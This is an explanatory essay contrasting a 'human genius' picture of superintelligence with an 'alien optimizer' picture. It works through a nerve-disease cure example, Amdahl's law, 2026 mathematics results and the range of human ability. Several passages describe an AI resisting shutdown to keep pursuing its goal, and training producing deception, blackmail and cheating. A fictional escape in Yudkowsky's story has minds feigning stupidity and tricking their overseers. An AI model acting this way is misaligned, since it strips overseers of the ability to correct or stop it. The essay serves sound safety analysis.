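# Imagining superhuman AI as a very smart human or as an alien optimizer

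## The two pictures and the questions they answer

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, so anyone predicting what it would do has to reason from something else. Two pictures have long dominated these attempts. In one, the machine is a human genius who works faster than any person and runs in many copies. In the other, it is an alien optimizer, a mind unlike any that people have known, which pursues whatever goals it ended up with, however pointless they seem to people.

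The two pictures lead to different forecasts. Suppose people tell a superintelligent AI to cure a fatal nerve disease that affects a million patients. Someone who imagines a brilliant doctor and someone who imagines an alien optimizer will predict different things about how long the cure would take, what would go wrong, and what else the AI would do to the world in the process, even if both agree that it is clever enough to succeed.

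### Reasoning about a machine nobody has built

The idea of superhuman AI goes back at least to the mathematician Irving John Good, whose 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The now familiar definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect whose thinking is far better than that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Unlike Good's definition, Bostrom's allows for a few tasks at which humans stay ahead. Both definitions concern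 only performance, so a machine could satisfy either one while resembling a person closely or hardly at all, and it could have almost any goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists three ways to predict a superintelligent machine's behaviour. If its designers are competent enough to give it a stable goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it derives from a human template, by which Bostrom meant a detailed computer copy of a brain, we can expect it to keep some human motives, though he warned that the copying could corrupt its values. Even if we know nothing about its goals, we can expect a capable agent to take intermediate steps that would help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation. The genius picture relies on the second approach, though today the inheritance comes through human writing rather than a copied brain. The optimizer picture relies on the third.

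Reasoning from familiar minds risks anthropomorphism, or assuming without evidence that a non-human system thinks or wants as humans do. People do this with vending machines and cars. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women, as if a giant insect that evolved separately from humans would find women attractive. Anthropomorphism also distorts judgments of ability. People underestimate how much computation seeing and walking take because they do both easily, and early users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, credited it with far more understanding than it had.

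Comparisons between species have weaknesses too. People often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should therefore hesitate before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, called this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI. Carlsmith still thought some of the worry survives, because intelligent agents have already transformed the planet once.

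### The human genius

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives one of the most detailed versions of the genius picture in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything available to a person working at a computer, and it carries out tasks that last days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

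Amodei calls this AI, when it works on the nerve disease, a virtual biologist. It designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or tells human technicians what to run, and invents new ways of measuring. At 10 to 100 times human speed, it does a year's worth of a scientist's thinking in between four days and five weeks. Amodei also guesses that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. One reason he gives is that some discoveries were delayed because nobody had noticed them. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a component of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for gene editing.

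The genius picture still suggests that a cure would take years, though human researchers might need decades. Thinking faster does not make cells grow faster or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Animal experiments can take months, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The AI's mistakes would be ones that other scientists know how to look for, such as a promising hypothesis that fails or a dataset with a hidden confounder.

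In this picture, there would be few side effects beyond those of an ordinary research programme, but that depends on the AI's goals as well as its intelligence. Amodei counts clinical-trial law and the duty not to harm people among the limits on how fast the work could go, and explains that an aligned AI, one whose goals fit what people want, would not want to break them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he concedes that brilliance does not guarantee such restraint, since the geniuses could be anything from obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations".

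A critic quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a page on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite complaint that the picture is too modest, and sees no reason for progress to stop around the level of the best humans. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, but thinks other limits, like the slow growth of cells, will increasingly determine how fast science moves. For the nerve disease, that reply is fairly persuasive about how long a trial takes. It is less persuasive about whether a much more able system would need the same trials at all, and Amodei allows that better methods might replace some of them.

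### The alien optimizer

An optimizer is a system that searches for actions or plans that score highly by some measure of outcomes. It need not be mysterious or very intelligent. A satellite navigation program that looks for the quickest route is an optimizer, and so was Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The measure often takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that higher means more preferred. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as U(s), where s is a state of the world. Since no agent knows for certain what its actions will bring about, it has to average over the possibilities. The expected utility of an action a is

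EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

that is, the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability given the action, all added up. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing such a sum. One of the conditions is that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem puts no limit on what the agent prefers.

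Suppose an AI defines the utility of an outcome as minus the number of people living with the nerve disease, and it compares two plans. Careful trials have a 90% chance of ending the disease and a 10% chance of leaving all million patients ill, for an expected utility of −100,000. Giving every patient an untested gene therapy at once would kill a tenth of them, with a 99% chance of curing all the rest and a 1% chance of leaving those 900,000 ill, for an expected utility of −9,000. The optimizer chooses the untested therapy because its utility function doesn't count deaths, and patients who die no longer have the disease.

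Even if we fix the function by counting deaths as well, it still omits pain, or consent, or the hospital beds taken from everyone else. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) thinks there is very little chance of writing down human objectives completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world. He compares the result to the genie story, in which the third wish always goes on undoing the first two. On this view, a highly competent machine with an incomplete instruction can cause a catastrophe without any malice.

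Russell attributes the danger to fixed objectives rather than to optimizers in general. He would instead build machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it hands out the gene therapy and to let people switch it off, since their trying to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood them.

The optimizer is alien because its goals may be strange. Bostrom points out that a creature from another planet would at least have evolved, and might well care about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. In 2012, Bostrom thought such simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values.

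More recent versions no longer involve a simple goal written by a programmer. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies grow AIs more than they craft them, and that a grown AI will steer toward "something weird", which would cause human extinction as a side effect. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith describes the worry as a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn high scores in training but lead to disaster in new conditions. Carlsmith grants that this concern has real force but is less worried than Yudkowsky.

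In the nerve disease example, slow cells would delay the optimizer too, but trial law and consent would delay it only if its goals gave them weight or if violating them would get it caught, so it might move faster than the genius. The untested therapy could fully satisfy its utility function and still have enormous side effects, so some of the AI's worst results would not be mistakes by its own standards. The AI would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, whatever it feels about survival, because it cannot cure anything once it is off. If it is of the grown kind, it may have worked on cures only because they earned high scores in training, and it may turn to something else once it can.

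### Ability, profile and motives

Each picture answers three separate questions about the system: how able it is overall (its level), where it is strong and where it is weak (its capability profile), and which outcomes its behaviour keeps pushing toward (its motives).

An AI with a high overall level of ability can still have many different mixes of strengths and weaknesses. Russell contrasts a search engine, which has an excellent memory but cannot plan, with a chess program, which has the opposite strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect advanced AI to keep combining superhuman skill with errors that few humans would make, and conclude that a single bizarre failure or brilliant success does not settle how able a system is in general. So if an AI designs a drug no chemist could have found and then miscounts the tablets in a photograph, the miscount is no evidence against the drug, but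 the AI's success with the drug is also no reason to put it in charge of a pharmacy.

A system's level of intelligence also leaves its motives open. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals a real system is likely to have, and people on both sides of the debate sometimes forget that. LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* is named after a joke argument that because a powerful AI could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. The entry applies the same reasoning to medicine, where an AI's ability to save millions of lives does not show that it would save them. Its ability to wipe out humanity does not show that it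 would do that either.

An AI can also have human-like abilities without human-like motives, or the reverse. One AI might misread X-rays in ways a human wouldn't and still care about the patient as a good doctor does. Another might have exactly the strengths and weaknesses of a human neurology professor and not care whether anyone lives. Both pictures make these mixed cases easy to miss, because one pairs human-like abilities with human-like motives and the other pairs strange abilities with strange motives.

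The separation has limits. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives. In practice, the same training also shapes both what a model can do and what it tends to do.

### How developers make current models

Developers begin with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. Repeating this across trillions of words produces a base model, which can continue almost any document, whether a medical paper or a villain's speech. In the process, the model learns a great deal about the world and about the people who write.

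Developers then train the base model to behave as an assistant, using examples of good replies and ratings of its own answers. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem. The model attempts each task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Nobody writes a utility function for the finished model to follow. Amodei likens the process to growing something, and reports that it has produced deception, blackmail and cheating along with the intended behaviour. Each picture fits part of this process. The model learns human-like characters, or personas, from human text, and Amodei thinks later training mostly selects among them. Scoring by results is the part of training that looks most like building an optimizer.

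In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some very strong engineers had handed almost all their coding to AI. By December 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No public model yet exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

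## The machine as a very capable human

Imagining superhuman AI as a very capable human lets forecasters make quantitative estimates. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would think, but people know roughly what a gifted researcher gets done in a year, and they can ask what would change if that researcher worked ten times faster or had a million equally gifted colleagues. How far forecasters can take this approach depends on how the machine surpasses a human.

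### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superhuman intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide up work, as the members of a company or a scientific field do. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people who have some mental faculty and people who lack it.

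Speeding up one person has different effects from adding more people. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together finish only a little sooner than one would. A group does best when the work splits into independent parts, and even then it loses time to communication. Its main advantage is that its members know different things and try different approaches.

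Quality is harder to quantify, because nobody knows what it would mean to multiply it by ten. A million chimpanzees thinking at a hundred times their normal speed would presumably still not prove a theorem. But Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. A big enough group of fast geniuses could in time design a better kind of mind, so the genius picture may soon become inaccurate even if it correctly describes the first superhuman systems.

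### The country of geniuses

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is made up of many copies of an AI. Its power comes mostly from their speed and number, though each copy is also somewhat better than the best humans and should be able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

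A company could run many copies of a model because training takes an enormous number of chips, and the same chips can run the model once training ends. Amodei based his figure of millions of copies on the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. He based his estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. Larger models run more slowly and newer chips run faster, and he thought the two effects had roughly cancelled out. Reading and writing speed is a weak guide to how long a model takes to have a good idea, since research also includes false starts.

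In his January 2026 essay, Amodei used this picture to pose a security problem. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when, around 2027, a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The adviser has to decide what to worry about. Amodei writes that AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than humans, but he assumes that this country takes only ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes.

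Amodei's adviser would want to know what the country intends, and whether it could dominate the world militarily. If its people just follow orders, like mercenaries, terrorists might hire them. A dictator or a rogue company might have built the country to seize power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth among very few people, and the speed of change might itself be destabilizing. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would probably call the situation the most serious threat in a century, possibly ever.

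The comparison is useful because governments already assess rival countries' abilities and intentions separately. It describes the machine's abilities but not its intentions.

### Copies times speed

Fifty million geniuses at ten times human speed would do 500 million person-years of thinking in one year. At a hundred times human speed they would do five billion, as much as if more than half the people alive were geniuses working on research.

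Discoveries may not grow in proportion to the number of researchers. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion points out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while the modern world may have a thousand times as many composers as Mozart's Vienna but has not produced a thousand Mozarts. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The commenter blames the way scientists organize their work, because people in a field can notice and absorb only so many new results. Others reply that earlier scientists solved the easy problems, and that a discovery like general relativity can be made only once. Which explanation is right matters for the country of geniuses, because copies of a model might read each other's results much faster than human scientists do, but they would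 still face the harder problems that remain.

There is also a limit that has nothing to do with talent. Suppose a cure for the nerve disease would take human researchers ten years, of which they would spend eight thinking, reading and writing and two waiting for cells, animals and patients. If an AI does the eight years of thinking ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 years. If it thinks a hundred times faster, the project takes just under 2.1 years. No amount of speed brings it below two. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the original time and everything else goes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

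S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up part of it. If a fifth of the time is spent waiting, w is 0.2. The overall speed-up is then 3.6 for a mind ten times faster and 4.8 for a mind a hundred times faster, and it can never exceed 5.

Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar forecast for technology in general, a century of progress in a decade. By the same formula, a single line of research can go ten times faster only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of its original time, unless the AI also shortens the waits.

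Extra copies allow thousands of experiments to run at once, though they don't make any single experiment finish sooner. This explains why Amodei, in his 2024 essay, is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though the first implies a yearly rate at least as high. He argues that experiments and new equipment need a minimum time and a certain number of rounds, because some facts cannot be worked out by logic alone. After that delay, many lines of research can produce results together. A forecaster who multiplies copies by speed could therefore be badly wrong about the first year but roughly right about the tenth.

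### What limits the returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker or one more machine. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and similarly, a laboratory may have more intelligence than it can use.

Besides the slowness of the physical world and the constraints of law and human institutions, Amodei lists three other limits. One is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Another is complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets us predict only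 slightly further ahead. The last is physical law, which rules out travel faster than light and sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit of information.

Some of these limits weaken with time. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of them, for instance by developing experiments on cells that replace experiments on live animals. More effective treatments can also shorten clinical trials. Many trials are long because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which work very well, in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could arguably have done it in about two.

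He also gives a reason to think talent is scarce. Arguably, more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. If luck or slow experiments were the main constraint, the discoveries should be spread among more people. This evidence is suggestive, but successful scientists also attract money, equipment and good students, which make a second discovery easier whatever their talent.

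### A civilization of Einsteins

Amodei imagines a genius sped up by a factor of at most a few hundred. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* gives a whole civilization of geniuses a speed advantage of roughly 60 billion times, to convey a mind that he does not consider human at all.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker, with one star each second becoming either brighter or dimmer. They stop after a month and a half and about four million bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a picture, and some propose that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and physicists use the changes between the two to write equations of motion. They have to correct the equations after the third picture, but by the fifth they can predict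 nearly everything they see.

The pictures are frames of a video, and the senders are tentacled beings who run the humans' universe as a simulation. Millennia later, the humans realize that the aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that their makers are not very bright, and they pretend to be stupid too. They study alien psychology, talk their way onto the alien internet, and trick someone into mixing vials that assemble into tiny machines. The time from the aliens' first attempts at conversation to this escape is half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

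The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its programmers. Readers can't imagine having a better kind of mind, but they can imagine having more time and a larger number of clever colleagues, so Yudkowsky builds the superhuman feat entirely from those. To the humans, the work feels like patient, ordinary science. Yudkowsky intends the feat as a lower bound on what a superhuman AI could do. He elsewhere places Einstein only a little above the village idiot in intelligence, and he thinks a mind designed to learn from evidence would need far less data than this civilization did.

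Yudkowsky's best-known example is that a superintelligence watching a webcam would already be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, written by a computational physicist, calls this wrong or at least misleading. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by only about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrow claim, which was only that relativity would be among the hypotheses, perhaps behind Newton's theory. But someone would still have to collect the data needed to know which hypothesis was right, and even the Einsteins in the story had to wait ten years for each new frame.

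The story is a poor guide to what an AI would want. Its humans want to survive, which readers find natural, but Yudkowsky does not expect an AI to have human goals. The careful thinkers in the story also warn against assuming that whoever is moving the stars has familiar motives.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the picture of AI as a human genius because proving theorems involves almost no waiting, unlike experiments that require cells to grow. Many fast geniuses should therefore make a large difference quickly.

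In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes. That month, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted only three problems from several famous lists that people had solved with AI that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

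Then, in October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

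djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

The counts don't support the sceptical explanation that AI got these results mainly by searching tirelessly for counterexamples, rather than by working like a gifted person. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, and a fast machine can try a great many cases. But among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21%. A counterexample also doesn't have to come from blind search. The mathematician Terence Tao, in his July 2026 post *A digestion of the Jacobian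 conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example was extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up by brute force.

The results therefore look more like the work of a mind with good ideas than of a search engine for odd cases. It is harder to tell whether they show quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he has no doubt mathematicians could put the ideas in all 372 papers to new uses once they understood them. That suggests humans can still understand the proofs, though following a proof is much easier than finding one. The breadth of the October release and the few hours spent on each problem suggest a country of geniuses more than a single one. There were also many failures, since more than nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI posed led to no published result.

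The genius picture could still mislead people about what the solutions are worth. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) illustrates how even humans can solve a problem without advancing understanding. Bessis once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote out a proof. By claiming the result, he removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up.

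In people, solving hard problems is usually a good proxy for other abilities. Someone who proves a great conjecture can normally also explain the proof, teach it, and say which question to ask next, so a medal for solving problems rewards all of these abilities. A model that proves the same theorem might have them too, but we can't tell from the number of problems it has solved.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

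AI research involves more waiting than mathematics does, because researchers need chips to run their experiments and time to train each new model. They also benefit from any speed-up, since a better model can help build the next one. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was already substantially accelerating Anthropic's work and might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI did 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products.

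In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the author guesses that better methods, rather than more computing power, have driven about half of recent AI progress, and that AI able to do all the research could make these methods improve perhaps ten times faster. Good new ideas may become harder to find, and researchers may still have to run expensive experiments and retrain models from scratch, but the author considers none of these obstacles decisive.

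The best outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

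Both figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that many of the tasks have clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to messier work. He still finds the central result significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

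According to an October 2026 report by the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind, by contrast, said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

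Amdahl's law helps explain how AI can write most of the code and still speed up a research project only a little. If researchers spent 30% of their time writing code and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go only about 1.4 times faster, because deciding what to build and waiting for results would take as long as before.

DeepMind's position also seems to have shifted. In an interview reported by The News International in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two companies use different measures and may be at different stages. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for the whole field also conflicts less with DeepMind's October account than a doubling does. A doubling at one company would still be important, but it is well short of the tenfold increase that full automation might bring.

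### Beyond the best human

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, among others, complains that Amodei's geniuses are not superhuman enough, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *On the Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei's reply that other limits will set the pace depends on how long those limits last. Critics expect much more capable systems to shorten the waiting time itself, for example by building robots that run experiments far faster than human technicians can. In the nerve disease example, cutting the two years of waiting to a tenth would raise the maximum speed-up from 5 to 50. Amodei agrees that intelligence will find ways around many obstacles, so the disagreement is largely about when. Evidence from mathematics or software cannot settle this, because little of the work in either involves living cells or patients.

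### Many copies of one mind

Fifty million copies of one model might not disagree with one another, or notice mistakes that others missed, the way fifty million human geniuses would. The humans would have different teachers, blind spots and loyalties.

If a reviewer overlooks a certain kind of flaw in a drug trial one time in a hundred, three reviewers who make mistakes independently will all overlook it only one time in a million. Three copies of the same model reading the same documents are likely to overlook it together, so the chance that all three miss it could stay close to one in a hundred. Bostrom argues that digital minds have an advantage because copies could share the same goals, which would make cooperation easier, but copies that share a bad goal will also cooperate in pursuing it.

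Developers can create some variety by training copies for different roles or by having one company's model check another's. Amodei doubts that this is enough for AI systems to restrain one another as people do. Companies use similar methods to train their models and make them behave well, so those methods might fail everywhere at once, and most systems may even derive from a few base models. Even among people, a balance of power has sometimes come close to failing.

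### Treating a model as an insider

Amodei grants that comparing an AI to a genius does not settle what its motives would be. He rejects both the claim that training must produce an AI that single-mindedly seeks power and the claim that a trained model will simply do what it is told.

People may nevertheless assume good motives without noticing, because great ability in humans often comes with restraint. Amodei gives the example of biological weapons. Someone who can release a plague has probably spent years training as a molecular biologist, and is likely disciplined, with a promising career to lose. Few people have both this skill and the desire to kill at random. An AI that anyone can rent would give expert ability to people who lack the expert's reasons for caution. The AI itself would not have spent years in a laboratory either, and its training might or might not have given it similar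 restraint.

Companies already have some experience with powerful people whose motives they can't see. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had advised companies to treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. He added that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. A bank can limit a trader's access, keep records and require a second signature for large transfers without knowing whether the trader is honest. The same precautions make sense for a model whether it resembles a loyal employee or an alien optimizer.

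They would need some changes, though. Employees know they could lose their jobs or go to prison, but nobody knows whether any comparable threat would deter a model. A model is also much faster. If it works at 100 times human speed and the authorized person takes an hour to notice a problem, it will have done two and a half weeks of full-time human work by then. Stopping one copy may not be enough, because any other copy given the same task may have the same fault.

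## How wide the range of human ability is

Picturing AI as a human genius works best while AI is near that level. How long it stays there depends partly on the human range, meaning the span of ability between the least and most able humans, on one task or overall. If the range is narrow, AI could go within weeks from the level of a struggling student to beyond any scientist who ever lived, and the picture would apply only briefly. If the range is wide, people might work for years with systems that are better than most professionals but worse than the best.

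### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a narrow range in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that people usually picture a scale of intelligence running from the village idiot to Einstein because other humans are the only minds they deal with socially. He instead draws a longer line that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near its left end, with the last two almost touching, and that continues far to the right.

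Yudkowsky's main reason is anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic advantages, which Yudkowsky calls "engine tweaks", but two people's brains differ far less in design than a person's and a chimpanzee's. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of the two was Einstein.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to science fiction. He had first read about computers the size of Jupiter at age twelve, and he thought those belonged at the right-hand end.

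This explanation deals with only one part of the diagram. Suppose the chimpanzee is at 1, the village idiot at 2, Einstein at 10 and the planet-sized computer at a million. Yudkowsky would be right that all humans are close together compared with what might lie above them, and Hofstadter would also be right that Einstein is much further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from the chimpanzee. Hofstadter's part of the diagram matters more for forecasting the next few years of AI, since AI has to cross the human range before it can go far beyond it.

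### Design, performance and effort

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay at the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon pointed out that the diagram could show either how much design work a mind takes or how much that mind can accomplish. If it shows design work, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is obviously much larger than any gap between humans, because it took far longer to evolve. This is less obvious if the diagram shows accomplishment, since a chimpanzee and a village idiot have both contributed nothing to physics.

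Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but expected the two diagrams to look fairly similar. He replied that anyone can make Einstein's lead as large as they like by choosing a measure such as the number of times a person has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces accomplishments. An identical twin of Einstein locked in an asylum would accomplish much less with the same brain.

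AI forecasts need a third quantity, the time or effort developers would take to get a machine from one level to the other. Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly about design, but people have used his diagram to predict effort. A small difference in design can produce a large difference in performance, and neither tells us how much effort it would take to close the gap. For example, two copies of a chess program might differ by one mistyped character, and one plays like a grandmaster while the other crashes on its first move. Repairing the faulty copy might take a minute or a week, depending on whether the programmer knows where to look.

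AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI, makes a similar point about runners in *The range of human intelligence*. Runners' bodies have nearly the same design, but the fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile about four times as fast.

The same page gives some evidence that people's intellectual performance varies even more. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Most of these people were presumably above average, so the gap across the whole population should be larger.

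These ratios are hard to interpret, though. A score of zero on the Putnam partly reflects how hard the examiners made the questions. On an easier exam, the same students might have scored 60 where the winner scored 100. AI Impacts also acknowledges that the differences may come from learning, or from skills that have little to do with intelligence.

Yudkowsky suspects that upbringing explains a lot of the differences between people. He imagines a virus that kills enough clever people to lower the distribution of IQ by one standard deviation, or 15 points. He argues that the next generation would still have physicists. They would be people who in our world might have managed a McDonald's, but their teachers would have thought them bright from an early age and educated them accordingly. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the new physicists would discover as much as the old ones.

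Another commenter at Overcoming Bias thinks the width of the range depends on the kind of thinking. Einstein and the village idiot both learned their native language without lessons, and both can guess what other people want. Chimpanzees can do much less of this. But Einstein may be further from the village idiot in slow, deliberate reasoning than Yudkowsky's diagram suggests. If so, it matters a great deal which kind of thinking an AI needs for its work.

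### How long machines took to cross

We can't infer how quickly machines will improve from evidence about brains and exam results. AI Impacts therefore looked at the history of individual tasks and measured how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to at or near the level of the best humans.

| Task | Reached the lower level | Reached the upper level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
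| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 (to high professional level) |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 (untrained to trained human) |

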